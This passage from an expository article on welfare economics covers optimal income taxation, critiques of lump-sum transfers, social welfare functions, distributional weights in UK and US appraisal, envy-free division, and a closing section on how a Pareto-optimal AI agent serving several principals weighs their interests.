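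He suggested adding taxes based on other signs of ability, such as hours worked or even IQ tests. If the planner in the first example could see hours, Ada could no longer pass for Ben by making 2 units in 12 minutes, but she could still do so by working slowly for a full hour. Under the promise of 6 units each, that would give her a utility of 5, the same as she gets by making 10. Equal shares would therefore just be possible, but anything better for Ben would not. Hammond reports that he and Partha Dasgupta reached the same conclusion for Mirrlees's model in 1980. When the government sees both income and hours, the best scheme that gives no reason to hide ability leaves all workers equally well off.

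### Pareto efficient taxes

Mirrlees's government maximises a particular measure of welfare, so his results depend on how that measure compares people. In work published from 1982 onwards, Stiglitz asked how much one can say about taxes without such a comparison. He used Lange's method of fixing one group's utility and maximising the other's, but also required that taxes raise a set amount of revenue and that neither group prefer the bundle meant for the other. A tax system is Pareto efficient in this sense if no other system the government could operate would help one group without harming the other.

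With two groups, there are three cases.

- If the government wants an outcome close to what the market would produce, neither group is tempted to imitate the other, and the government can do as well as if it knew everybody's ability.
- If it wants to help the less able group a lot, the abler group is tempted to imitate them. Stiglitz calls this the normal case.
- If it wants to take a lot from the less able group, the temptation can run the other way.

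In the normal case, the abler group should pay no tax on the last unit they earn. If they did, the government could offer them a new bundle in which they earn slightly more and keep nearly all of the extra. They would gain, revenue would rise slightly, and nobody less able would want the new bundle. Their total tax can still be large, as when Ada gives up 3.6 of her 10 units. *Pareto Efficient Tax Structures* extends the result to any finite number of groups, showing that the group paying the largest total tax faces no distortion.

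This result is of little use for deciding how to tax the rich in general. It applies only at the very top of the range, and in one version of Mirrlees's model the best marginal rate falls towards zero so slowly that zero is a poor approximation even for the most skilled 1%.

Efficiency still rules out some taxes. In the flat-tax example, cutting the rate from 75% to 50% makes both Ada and Ben better off, even after counting their extra work. Ben's best rate is 48%. Between 0% and 48%, every increase helps Ben and harms Ada, so all those rates are efficient among flat taxes. The first three rows of the planner's table are also efficient, although Ben eats nearly three times as much in the third as in the first.

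The limits on information therefore rule out some distributions but leave many others possible. Stiglitz writes that economists had hoped this research would provide a "scientific" basis for progressive taxation, but that it has not and does not seem able to. Choosing among Pareto efficient taxes still requires someone to weigh one person's loss against another's gain.

### Why Baumol called the theorem a fairy tale

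Baumol's "fairy tale" remark, which Blaug endorses, rests on the claim that lump-sum transfers are impossible, not just difficult. Governments make transfers to correct a distribution they object to, and that distribution results partly from what people do. People who expect to pay or receive transfers will therefore change their behaviour, so the transfers are not lump-sum. As Blaug notes, a tax on everyone whose surname begins with a vowel would avoid this problem, but it would have no political support and would not particularly help the poor.

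The problem grows when people can plan ahead. Suppose everybody starts out like Ben and can become like Ada through training that uses up 3 units of food. Training raises output from 2 to 10, so without transfers it is well worth doing. Now suppose people expect the planner to leave those who make 10 with 6.4 units and those who make 2 with 5.6. Training would then bring only 0.8 more units and use up 3, so nobody would train. The transfer did not reduce output when abilities were fixed, but people who expect it may never acquire those abilities.

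Blaug calls it "almost scandalous" to assume that a solution for a static economy also works for a growing one. Hammond came to a similar view in later work, finding that the second theorem fails even with ideal lump-sum transfers in each period if people understand that their investments today will affect how much the government redistributes tomorrow.

Baumol's word "impossible" is too strong for some transfers. An equal payment to everybody is lump-sum, and the tax on land rent in Coles and Hammond's example worked like a lump-sum transfer. His argument does apply to transfers that depend on skill, effort or savings, which include most of those a government would need to reach a chosen point on the frontier. The textbook chapter *Lump-Sum Redistributions and Public Sector Theory* notes that no major tax or transfer programme in the United States is lump-sum.

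### When hidden information spoils the market too

The advice to separate efficiency from distribution also assumes that markets produce efficient outcomes. In 1986 Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz argued that they generally do not when buyers and sellers have different information or when some markets are missing. Market outcomes in these cases are usually not *constrained efficient*, meaning that even a government with no more information than the traders could make a Pareto improvement.

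Suppose, for example, that every driver has full accident insurance, and a weekly drink before driving adds 3 to the expected cost of that driver's accidents. Each driver values the drink at 2 more than its price. Insurers cannot see who drinks, so they charge everyone the same premium, and no driver can lower it by abstaining. Everybody therefore drinks and pays 3 more in premiums for a net benefit of 2. A tax of 3 on each drink would stop the drinking and leave every driver better off by 1. The government could collect the tax from sellers, so it would not need to know how much each person drinks.

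Bisin, Geanakoplos and colleagues (2011), in *Markets and contracts*, confirmed the result in a general model of competitive markets. Sellers in their model have some discretion over what they deliver, such as the quality of the corn, and buyers receive the average of what all sellers deliver. In almost every such economy, some set of taxes on trades, at the same rates for everybody, would make some people better off and nobody worse off.

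Their conclusion depends on trade being anonymous. Work that began with Edward Prescott and Robert Townsend in 1984 assumes instead that somebody can observe and restrict each person's trades. Markets can then be efficient given the hidden information, as they would be in the example if insurers could see every drink and charge for it.

The result also does not show how large the gains are. They could be too small to justify the cost of collecting the tax, and a government that misjudged the rate could make matters worse. Defenders of markets can therefore accept the result and still doubt that real governments would improve on the market outcome, but they can no longer claim that the first welfare theorem proves that outcome efficient.

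Hidden information also makes the two halves of the advice depend on each other. If the government cannot redistribute money without cost, a policy that changes what people earn before tax may reduce that cost. *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures* concludes that governments need to take into account a policy's effects on market incomes where taxes cannot directly offset them. A training programme that raised Ben's output from 2 to 4 would reduce the need for redistribution through taxes, so its effect on distribution would count in its favour even under an ideal income tax.

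### Legal rules or the income tax?

A more modest version of the advice does not need lump-sum transfers. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that courts and regulators should choose efficient rules and leave redistribution to the income tax, even though it discourages work.

Suppose courts make richer people pay more for the accidents they cause, and this costs them an expected 10 for every extra 1,000 they earn. The rule discourages earning just as a 1% tax would. It also makes the rich too careful, because they pay for more harm than they cause. Suppose these excessive precautions waste another 2 for every extra 1,000 earned. The government could return to ordinary damages, raise the income tax by one percentage point, and still transfer 10 to the poor without wasting the 2. On this argument, redistributing through legal rules discourages earning as much as redistributing the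 same amount through taxes, and it also distorts the behavior that the rules govern.

The argument requires considering the legal rule and the tax system together. Kaplow makes a similar point about research in an overview of efficiency and redistribution, warning that specialised work can mislead policymakers unless somebody checks how it connects to the whole.

Anthony Atkinson and Stiglitz had reached a related result in 1976, that a government with a good income tax may have no reason to tax some goods more than others. According to *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures*, this result applies to taxes on capital only if people's choices among goods do not depend on how much they work, and the only hidden difference between people is how productive they are. But people also differ in health, family duties and luck. In 2000, Chris Sanchirico used such differences to argue against Kaplow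 and Shavell. If people's behavior in the situations a law governs reveals something about who is badly off that their income does not, a rule that uses this information can do some things an income tax cannot.

The legal scholar Zachary Liscow raises a different objection, which is that the transfers are often never made. In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), he argued that rules chosen by willingness to pay tend to favour the rich, who can pay more. Suppose a city can build one of two roads. The first would save 1,000 high earners an hour each, which they value at 40. The second would save 2,000 low earners an hour each, which they value at 10. The first is worth 40,000 in total and the second 20,000, so lawyers and officials who use "efficient" to mean the highest total willingness to pay would build the first. Neither road is a Pareto improvement on the other.

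If the government built the first road and taxed the high earners 25,000 to pay the low earners, both groups would be better off than with the second road. Without that payment, the low earners get nothing. The next project, judged the same way, is likely to favour the high earners again.

Kaplow and Shavell's comparison does not answer this objection, because it assumes that the government will adjust the tax. Their defenders can reply that a legislature able to settle on a distribution could also undo whatever the courts did, by cutting taxes on people who lose from legal rules. If so, a court that favoured the poor would only cause waste. But if the legislature does not respond to the courts at all, the low earners get neither the road nor the money.

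Legal rules can also fail to help the people they are meant to help. A law that gives tenants better heating at the landlord's expense may raise the rent, much as the food subsidy in Coles and Hammond's example raised the price that sellers received. A rule about accidents helps only poor people who have accidents with rich people. An official choosing between the two roads can help more directly, since the second road would save low earners 2,000 hours whether or not the legislature passed a transfer.

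## What has to be added to choose among efficient allocations?

Stiglitz could identify Pareto efficient taxes without comparing people's welfare, but choosing among them requires a principle that ranks efficient outcomes. Economists usually write such a principle as a social welfare function, which Abram Bergson proposed in 1938 and Paul Samuelson developed in 1947.

If u is Ada's utility and v is Ben's, the function gives each outcome a number W(u, v), with higher numbers for better outcomes. If W rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, the best feasible outcome is always Pareto optimal, because any Pareto improvement on it would have a higher W. Apart from that, the function can represent almost any view about distribution, as long as its ranking is complete and consistent. Bergson wanted economists to state exactly which value judgements their advice depended on, but his function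 does not supply those judgements.

Voting can't always supply them either. Suppose Ada, Ben and a third person, Cleo, vote on three ways to divide 100 loaves, with the shares listed in that order: (60, 40, 0), (0, 60, 40) and (40, 0, 60). Ben and Cleo prefer the second to the first, Ada and Cleo prefer the third to the second, and Ada and Ben prefer the first to the third. All three divisions are efficient, but each loses to another by two votes to one.

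Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a method must turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a consistent group ranking. If it always respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, then it must always follow the same person's ranking. Sen has long argued that the solution is to use information that rankings don't contain, such as who is worse off or who gains more.

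### Four rules on one frontier

Suppose each loaf gives Ada 2 units of utility and Ben 1, and that these units are comparable. If Ada gets x of the 100 loaves, her utility is 2x and Ben's is 100 − x. The Pareto frontier is the straight line from (200, 0) to (0, 100).

| Rule | What it maximises | Ada's loaves | Utilities of Ada and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | u + v | 100 | (200, 0) |
| Nash product | u × v | 50 | (100, 50) |
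| Maximin | The smaller of u and v | 33.3 | (66.7, 66.7) |
| Sum with a weight of 3 on Ben | u + 3v | 0 | (0, 100) |

The utilitarian rule maximizes the plain sum. Moving a loaf from Ben to Ada always raises the total by 1, so Ada gets everything. The Nash product comes from the mathematician John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Here it is 2x(100 − x), which is largest when x is 50. Maximin gives bread to whoever is worse off until the two are equally well off.

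The last rule multiplies Ben's utility by a *welfare weight*, w. Moving a loaf from Ada to Ben then changes the total by w − 2, so the rule gives Ben every loaf if w is above 2 and none if it is below 2. If w is exactly 2, every efficient split is equally good.

All four outcomes are efficient, so objecting to waste doesn't help us choose among them. Maximizing the plain sum counts both people equally but still leaves Ben with no bread. Sen objected to this feature of utilitarianism in 1973. If Ben benefits less from each loaf because he has a disability, maximizing the sum gives him less bread, though many people would think his disability entitles him to more.

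A utilitarian can answer that the example is unrealistic, because a starving person's first loaf matters far more than a well-fed person's hundredth. If Ada's utility is 2 ln x and Ben's is ln(100 − x), the sum is largest when Ada gets 66.7 loaves and Ben gets 33.3. Ben no longer starves, but he still gets half as much as Ada because bread does less for him, which is what Sen objects to.

Intermediate rules are possible too. One family maximises the sum of u^(1−r)/(1−r) and v^(1−r)/(1−r), where r, which somebody still has to choose, sets how strongly the rule penalises inequality of utility. It becomes the plain sum when r is 0, the Nash product as r approaches 1 and maximin as r grows without limit. In the original example, an r of 2 gives Ada 41.4 loaves.

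### What the rules need to compare

Adding 1,000 to Ben's utility would not change which allocation has the largest sum of utilities, because only the gain from each extra loaf matters. Multiplying his utility by 3 would change it, since each loaf would then add 3 for Ben and 2 for Ada. The new numbers represent Ben's preferences just as well, and using them has the same effect as giving his original utility a weight of 3. So a weight has no meaning until somebody fixes the unit of each person's utility.

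Maximin compares utility levels, so it requires knowing who is worse off, but not by how much. If we replace both utilities by their square roots, Ada and Ben are still equally well off when she has 33.3 loaves, so maximin makes the same choice. Maximizing the sum would now give her 66.7 loaves instead of 100. But if we add 1,000 to Ben's utility alone, he is better off than Ada in every split, so maximin gives her all the bread.

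Rawls, whose theory of justice made maximin famous, compared people's shares of "primary goods" instead of their utilities. Primary goods, such as income and basic rights, are useful whatever a person wants from life. By that measure the equal split of the loaves is best, even though Ada enjoys bread more.

Maximizing the Nash product doesn't require comparing Ada's utility with Ben's. If we multiply Ben's utility by 3, every product triples and the largest is still at 50 loaves each. The rule does need a zero point for each person, which in Nash's theory is what they would have if they failed to agree. If Ada could keep 20 loaves without an agreement and Ben would have none, the product of their gains is largest when she gets 60. The rule therefore favours the person with the better alternative to an agreement. It also depends on how large each person's gains are relative to that person's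 other gains. Squaring Ada's utility, for example, would raise her share from 50 loaves to 66.7.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding utilities. It concerns lotteries, such as a coin toss between two allocations. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Harsanyi made three assumptions:

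- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- The group's ranking of lotteries also follows expected utility, using a function W.
- If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, the group ranks them equally.

It follows that W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant, or au + bv + c for two people. If the group also accepts every Pareto improvement, we can take a and b to be positive.

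By the third assumption, W can depend only on u and v. In the loaves example, a coin toss that gives all the bread to either Ada or Ben has expected utilities of (100, 50), the same as an equal split, so the group must value the two equally at W(100, 50). By the second assumption, the group's value for the coin toss is the average of W(200, 0) and W(0, 100), so W(100, 50) must equal that average. The same reasoning applies to any two outcomes and any probability, so W at a weighted average of two utility pairs must equal the same weighted average of W at each pair. W must therefore be linear, which means it is a weighted sum of u and v plus a constant.

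The Nash product fails this test. It is 0 at (200, 0) and (0, 100), but 5,000 at (100, 50). A planner who ranked lotteries by the average product would prefer the equal split to the coin toss, although Ada and Ben are both indifferent between them.

Harsanyi's assumptions do not determine the weights a and b. Equal weights, which give Ada all the bread, satisfy them, and so do weights of 1 for Ada and 3 for Ben, which give it all to Ben. The theorem restricts the form of the social welfare function but does not determine which end of this frontier maximizes it.

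Harsanyi had a separate argument for equal weights. He imagined an impartial observer with an equal chance of becoming anyone in the group. This observer would value an allocation at the group's average utility, and maximising the average is the same as maximising the sum. But the observer has to judge whether being Ada with 60 loaves is better than being Ben with 70. This is an interpersonal comparison, so the argument already depends on a common scale of utility. Rawls used a similar device but denied that people in that position should rely on equal probabilities, and arrived at a principle close to maximin.

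The second assumption is also open to dispute. Suppose there is only one indivisible loaf, and the group thinks it equally good for Ada or Ben to have it. Expected utility then makes a coin toss as good as handing the loaf to Ada. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Separately, Sen argued that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between lotteries. Someone who dislikes risk does not necessarily get less benefit from a large gain, so the sum of these utilities may not measure total welfare.

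### The weights behind a market outcome

Leaving the division to a market still implies a set of weights. In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi proved that every competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of utilities if those utilities are concave, which implies that extra goods add less and less utility. Each person's weight is the inverse of their *marginal utility of wealth*, the utility that one more unit of wealth would bring.

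To see why, let λᵢ be person i's marginal utility of wealth and let p be the price of bread. In equilibrium, a little more bread adds λᵢp per loaf to that person's utility, since otherwise they would buy more or less. Multiplying by the weight 1/λᵢ gives p for everyone. Moving a little bread from one person to another therefore leaves the weighted sum unchanged, and the same is true of every other good. When utilities are concave, an allocation that no small move can improve maximizes the weighted sum.

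Suppose each person's utility in the bread and cloth economy is the logarithm of loaves times metres, which ranks bundles as before. At equal prices, someone with wealth w buys w/2 of each good, so their utility is 2 ln(w/2) and one more unit of wealth adds 2/w. That is 1/90 for Ada, whose wealth is 180, and 1/10 for Ben, whose wealth is 20. The inverses are 90 and 10, or 0.9 and 0.1 when scaled to add up to 1.

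These weights equal Ada's and Ben's shares of wealth. A planner who maximised 0.9 times Ada's utility plus 0.1 times Ben's would give her 90 of each good and him 10, which is also the market allocation. With equal weights, the planner would give each person 50 of each good.

The weights depend on the utility scale, so 0.9 and 0.1 do not by themselves show that the market outcome gives Ada's well-being nine times the weight of Ben's. If utility is instead the square root of loaves times metres, someone with wealth w gets utility w/2, so an extra unit of wealth adds half a unit of utility for either of them. The Negishi weights are then equal, though Ada still has nine times as much of everything. All efficient allocations also have the same total utility on this scale, so the market outcome is tied with the rest. Only someone who thinks that the logarithm measures well-being, so that a given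 percentage increase in wealth is worth the same to everyone, should read 0.9 and 0.1 as a bias towards the rich.

Some economic models of climate policy, including William Nordhaus's RICE model, use Negishi weights to study emissions separately from redistribution. Maximizing an unweighted sum of utilities would require very large transfers from rich regions to poor ones. With logarithmic utility, a region with an income of $50,000 a head gets 25 times the weight per person of a region with $2,000. A dollar of damage per person then counts the same in both, although it takes 25 times as large a share of income in the poorer region.

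### Adding up willingness to pay

Officials who compare projects usually add up how much people would be willing to pay for each one and subtract the costs. They rarely write down a social welfare function. The usual justification for this method is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do.

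The amount someone would pay for a small benefit is their gain in utility divided by their marginal utility of wealth. Adding up these amounts therefore weights each person's gain in utility by the inverse of their marginal utility of wealth, as Negishi's formula does.

Suppose Ada has 90,000 and Ben has 10,000, and each one's utility is the logarithm of their wealth. One project would raise Ada's utility by 0.01, and another would raise Ben's by 0.05. Ada would pay about 900 for her project, and Ben would pay about 490 for his. If the projects cost the same, the test favours Ada's, though Ben's raises utility by five times as much. As with the market, this is a bias only if the two utilities are comparable.

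The result of the test can also depend on who starts with which rights. Suppose Ada values noisy parties at 300. Ben would want 500 to put up with them but has only 100 to spend. If Ben has a right to quiet, Ada's gain is too small to compensate him, so allowing the parties fails the test. If Ada has a right to make noise, Ben cannot afford to compensate her, so stopping the parties fails the test.

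Hicks hoped that almost everybody would end up better off after a long series of such changes. That would be plausible if the gains were distributed at random, but willingness to pay rises with wealth, so the same people tend to gain each time.

### Distributional weights in Britain

A government can correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a *distributional weight*, which is larger for poorer groups. The UK government's *Green Book* (2026), its guidance on appraising public spending, sets out a formula:

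weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the group)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and make-up, because a family of four needs more money than a single person to live equally well. A group with half the national median income then has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, so a £1,000 gain to this group counts as about £2,460. The same gain to a group with twice the median counts as about £410. The guidance calls this number a welfare weight, although it is applied to money rather than utility.

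A review for the Department for Transport derives the formula by assuming that an extra pound adds y^(−1.3) to the utility of someone with income y. The weight is this amount divided by what the pound would add at the median income. Distributional weights therefore undo the weighting built into willingness to pay, and the total becomes an unweighted sum of utilities measured in pounds at the median income.

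The figure of 1.3 goes back to a 2008 study by Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell, who used surveys of happiness and life satisfaction to estimate how quickly the value of extra income falls. Robbins thought this kind of comparison had no scientific basis. The estimate is uncertain, and the government does not always use the same one. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting uses 1.0 when comparing present and future benefits, and cites another estimate of 1.5. The weight at half the median would be 2 with 1.0 and 2.83 with 1.5.

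The exact exponent often doesn't matter. In the earlier example of two roads, high earners would pay 40,000 in total for the first and low earners 20,000 for the second. If the high earners have twice the median income and the low earners half of it, the British weights change these totals to about 16,000 and 49,000, so the second road ranks higher. Any exponent above 0.5 would give the same ranking.

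British analysts do not have to use the weights for every proposal, and the effort must be proportionate to the distributional effects. Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer, stronger* welcomes the new edition's "stronger steer" towards weighting where it is relevant. Anyone who presents weighted results must show unweighted ones beside them, so a minister who rejects the weights can still see what the proposal is worth.

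The formula is hard to apply in practice. In May 2026 the government published a study of the problem, *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (Department for Transport, 2026). Its final report, *Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), accepts the arguments for weights but identifies serious obstacles. Only a few British transport models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for most of the others. Distributional weights are rare in official work worldwide, and Batley found no official use of them in transport.

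Another obstacle is that the traveller may not keep the benefit. If a faster train saves a low-paid commuter an hour a week, the landlord may raise the rent by the value of that hour. An analyst who applies the commuter's weight of 2.46 would then give extra weight to a gain that goes to the landlord. Conventional appraisal can avoid tracing the money only because it assumes that a pound is worth the same to whoever receives it. The researchers tried to estimate how much of the benefit passes to landowners, workers and consumers, but could not produce figures useful in practice.

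The department had developed a workaround that assigns weights by type of journey (means of transport, purpose and distance) instead of by income group. The researchers preferred weights by income group. Incomes probably vary more among people making the same type of journey than within an income group, and an average weight for the journey hides this variation. Journey weights would also prevent a minister from seeing how much of a scheme's benefit goes to poorer travellers.

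Appraisals can favour the poor without explicit weights. British transport analysts use something close to a common value of time for journeys outside work, whatever the traveller earns. If the two roads were for such journeys, the analysts might value every hour at the average of 20. The first road would save 1,000 hours, worth 20,000, and the second would save 2,000 hours, worth 40,000. The common value reverses the ranking because it counts a low earner's hour at twice what that person would pay for it. Multiplying the result by a full distributional weight would correct for low income twice.

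### The American weights and their repeal

In November 2023 the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal rules, adopted the same formula with an exponent of 1.4. It appeared in footnotes to Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers other federal programmes. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) describes the weights as a new option for agencies.

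| Group's income relative to the median | Weight with exponent 1.0 | Weight with exponent 1.3 (UK) | Weight with exponent 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 3.00 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| Half | 2.00 | 2.46 | 2.64 |
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Twice | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Ten times | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

All the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter opposing the weights. Opponents of the formula argue that it expresses the social welfare function of one administration, not of American society. If the median household income is $75,000, a household with an income of $1 million has a weight of about 0.03. Taking a dollar from that household would then be worthwhile even if only 3 cents reached a median household and the rest was wasted. Few voters who want higher taxes on the rich would accept that much waste.

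Opponents also argue that weights encourage wasteful ways of helping the poor. Suppose a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. With a weight of 4.66, saving the house from a flood counts as a benefit of about $116,000, so a flood barrier that costs median-income taxpayers $100,000 passes the weighted cost-benefit test. But the household would rather lose the house and receive $60,000 in cash, and the taxpayers would rather pay that than pay for the barrier. Defenders can answer that a weighted analysis would also rank the cash above the barrier, so the mistake is to leave out the cash option. If the agency has no power to pay cash, the alternative to the barrier is no help.

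*Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) describes the weights as a way to make each recorded dollar represent the same amount of utility, whatever the person's income. Leaving the weights out is also a choice, because counting everyone's dollars equally gives more weight to the utility of the rich if an extra dollar adds less to a rich person's utility than to a poor person's.

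The circular exempted risks of death from the weights. US agencies already use the same value for preventing a death whatever the victim's income, about $12 million at some agencies. The figure comes mainly from the extra wages workers accept for riskier jobs. If workers accept an extra $1,200 a year for a one in 10,000 risk of dying, 10,000 of them together receive an extra $12 million for one expected death. Poorer people would generally pay less to avoid the same risk, so a uniform figure gives their lives more weight than their own willingness to pay would.

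The American weights had little time to take effect. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new circular did not apply to proposed rules until March 2024. The first weighted analysis appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, the same year. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth piece is by someone who worked on that analysis at the Food and Drug Administration.

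On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), an order requiring OMB to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB did so in February. In April its director issued *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025), which replaced the 2023 version of Circular A-94 with the 1992 text. No later circular seems to have restored the weights.

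In 2026 the dispute continued over rules whose main purpose is to move money. An unweighted analysis counts taking $100 from one person and giving it to another as having no net effect, whoever the two people are. *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck, 2026) reports a proposal by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center to exempt tax and transfer rules from the cost-benefit analysis that the White House requires, on the grounds that it does not give useful guidance. The British government, meanwhile, kept its own weights in February 2026.

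### Dividing goods without comparing utilities

Another approach avoids comparing utilities between people. In 1967 the economist Duncan Foley proposed asking whether anyone would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. An allocation is *envy-free* if no one would. To apply the test, Ada and Ben each compare the two bundles using only their own preferences.

With only bread to divide, an envy-free allocation must give Ada and Ben equal amounts, because whoever had less would envy the other. Of the equal divisions, only 50 loaves each is efficient. This is true even though Ada gets 2 units of utility from each loaf and Ben gets 1.

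When there are several goods and people have different tastes, equal shares are envy-free but usually inefficient. Suppose Ada and Ben split 100 loaves and 100 metres of cloth equally, and then trade. Ada spends 80% of her wealth on bread and the rest on cloth, while Ben does the reverse. If a loaf and a metre of cloth each have a price of 1, each person has a wealth of 100. Ada buys 80 loaves and 20 metres, Ben buys 20 loaves and 80 metres, and both prefer the result to the equal split.

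In 1974 Hal Varian showed that allocations can be both efficient and envy-free, using a market in which everybody has the same wealth and faces the same prices. Each person could have bought anybody else's bundle but chose their own, so nobody envies anyone else. The outcome is also efficient by the first welfare theorem. The Wharton business school assigns course places with an approximate version of this method, giving students nearly equal budgets of artificial money.

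Maximising the Nash product also doesn't require comparing utilities between people. When utilities are linear and gains are measured from receiving nothing, it gives an equal-income market outcome. This is why maximising the product gave 50 loaves each in the example.

Envy-freeness doesn't always single out one allocation. Suppose Ada gets 2 units of utility from each loaf of bread and 1 from each metre of cloth, and Ben gets 1 from each loaf and 2 from each metre. Giving Ada all the bread and Ben all the cloth is efficient and envy-free. But Ada could also have up to 25 metres of the cloth without Ben envying her, and the allocation would still be efficient. At 25 metres, Ben gets 150 units of utility from his remaining 75 metres and would get the same from Ada's bundle, 100 from the bread and 50 from the cloth. Requiring equal incomes would select the first allocation, but only because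 it adds a stronger principle, that everybody has an equal claim to the goods. Someone who thinks Ada should keep more because she baked the bread will reject that principle.

Sometimes no allocation is both efficient and envy-free. This can happen when preferences are not convex, a condition the second welfare theorem also needed. Suppose there are 100 loaves and 50 metres of cloth, and Ada and Ben each have a utility equal to the larger of their two amounts. Since their tastes are the same, they must be equally well off if neither is to envy the other, which allows each a utility of at most 50. Giving Ada all the bread and Ben all the cloth raises her utility to 100 without lowering his, but then he envies her.

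Work causes a more serious conflict, which Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler pointed out in 1974. Suppose Ada can make 10 units of food in an hour and values an hour's leisure at 9 units, while Ben can make 2 and values the hour at 3. If Ben gets any food, efficiency requires Ada to work for the full hour and Ben to rest. Let a be her food and b his. Ada doesn't envy Ben if a is at least b + 9, and Ben doesn't envy Ada if a is at most b + 3. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one of them envies the other. If Ben gets no food, he envies Ada.

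Varian suggested a weaker test, under which Ben may object to Ada's position only if he would still prefer it when he had to produce as much as she does. He would need five hours to make 10 units, so he has no valid complaint if she eats everything she makes. This removes the conflict only by assuming that people are entitled to the rewards of their own ability, which egalitarians often deny. Giving everyone equal wealth, including the market value of their time, has the opposite drawback, because Ada's talent would make it harder for her to take time off. She would have to give up 10 units for an hour of leisure, while Ben would give up 2.

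Envy-freeness also ignores differences in need. Suppose Ben has an illness and needs 60 loaves to survive, while Ada needs 20. The equal split is the only efficient allocation in which neither envies the other's loaves, but it gives Ben too few to survive. A split of 35 for Ada and 65 for Ben would keep both alive, but Ada would envy him.

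## What does Pareto optimality tell an AI system that serves several people?

An AI system that acts for several people needs a rule for choosing among efficient outcomes, just as a government does. A family might share a household robot, a team might share an office assistant, and two countries might jointly own a powerful AI system. A *principal* is a person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, and people often argue that an agent with several principals should be Pareto optimal. Critch and Russell (2017) found in *Servant of Many Masters* that such an agent in effect maximises a weighted sum of its principals' utilities, but Pareto optimality does not determine the weights.

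### Dividing a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. It can give the whole cake to either of them or half to each. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none.

A *policy* is a plan for what the agent will do after anything it might observe. Each principal judges a policy by the utility they expect from it. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's.

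The three ways to divide the cake give Alice and Bob utilities of (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30). The robot can also choose between policies at random before it starts. A coin toss between the first two divisions gives expected utilities of (25, 10), halfway along the straight line between them. The utility pairs that the robot can reach therefore form a convex shape with straight edges. As in the proof of the second welfare theorem, we can draw a straight line that touches the shape at any point on its outer edge without cutting through it, but here the line's slope gives weights on the two people's utilities instead of prices.

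If Alice's weight is w and Bob's is 1 − w, giving Alice the whole cake scores 30w, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − w).

| Weight on Alice | What the robot does | Utilities of Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the whole cake | (0, 30) |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Gives each of them half | (20, 20) |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the whole cake | (30, 0) |

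At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice have the same score, so any lottery between them is optimal too.

All these policies are efficient. The criterion does rule out tossing a coin for the whole cake, which gives each of them an expected 15 when half a cake would give each 20. But if Bob knows only that the robot is Pareto optimal, he doesn't know whether he will get any cake.

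Equal weights do not guarantee an equal split either, because their effect depends on how each person's utilities are scaled. If we multiplied Bob's utilities by 3, a robot with equal weights would give him the whole cake.

### Why zero weights need care

Critch and Russell's result allows a principal to have a weight of zero, so it includes some wasteful policies. Suppose Alice is full after half a cake, so that half a cake and a whole cake are both worth 20 to her. If Bob's weight is zero, the weighted sum is 20 whether the robot gives him the other half or throws it away. Throwing it away therefore maximises the weighted sum, but it is not Pareto optimal.

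*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, used a weaker definition that is consistent with zero weights. It counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless another policy would make both principals better off. Throwing away half the cake is Pareto optimal under this definition, because no other policy could make Alice better off.

Under the usual definition, everybody's weight must be positive. Any policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal. Here, every Pareto optimal policy also maximises such a sum, because the set of reachable utilities has straight edges. But a positive weight does not guarantee Bob any cake. In the original example, he has a weight of 0.3 and gets none. His weight only ensures that the robot does not waste cake that he could have had without making Alice worse off.

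### When principals disagree about the facts

So far, the robot's weights have been fixed. If the principals share the same beliefs, efficiency requires only fixed weights, and the result has the same form as Harsanyi's theorem. Critch and Russell's main result concerns principals with different beliefs.

Suppose nobody has seen the cake yet. Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Neither cares about the colour. The robot could follow a policy of giving the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to an even split, which is worth 20 to each.

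A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a sum with fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. The colour does not change what either person gets from a slice, so the robot would generally make the same choice whatever the colour. With a weight of exactly 2/3 on Alice, it could use the colour to break a tie between splitting the cake and giving it all to her, but Bob would then expect at most 20.

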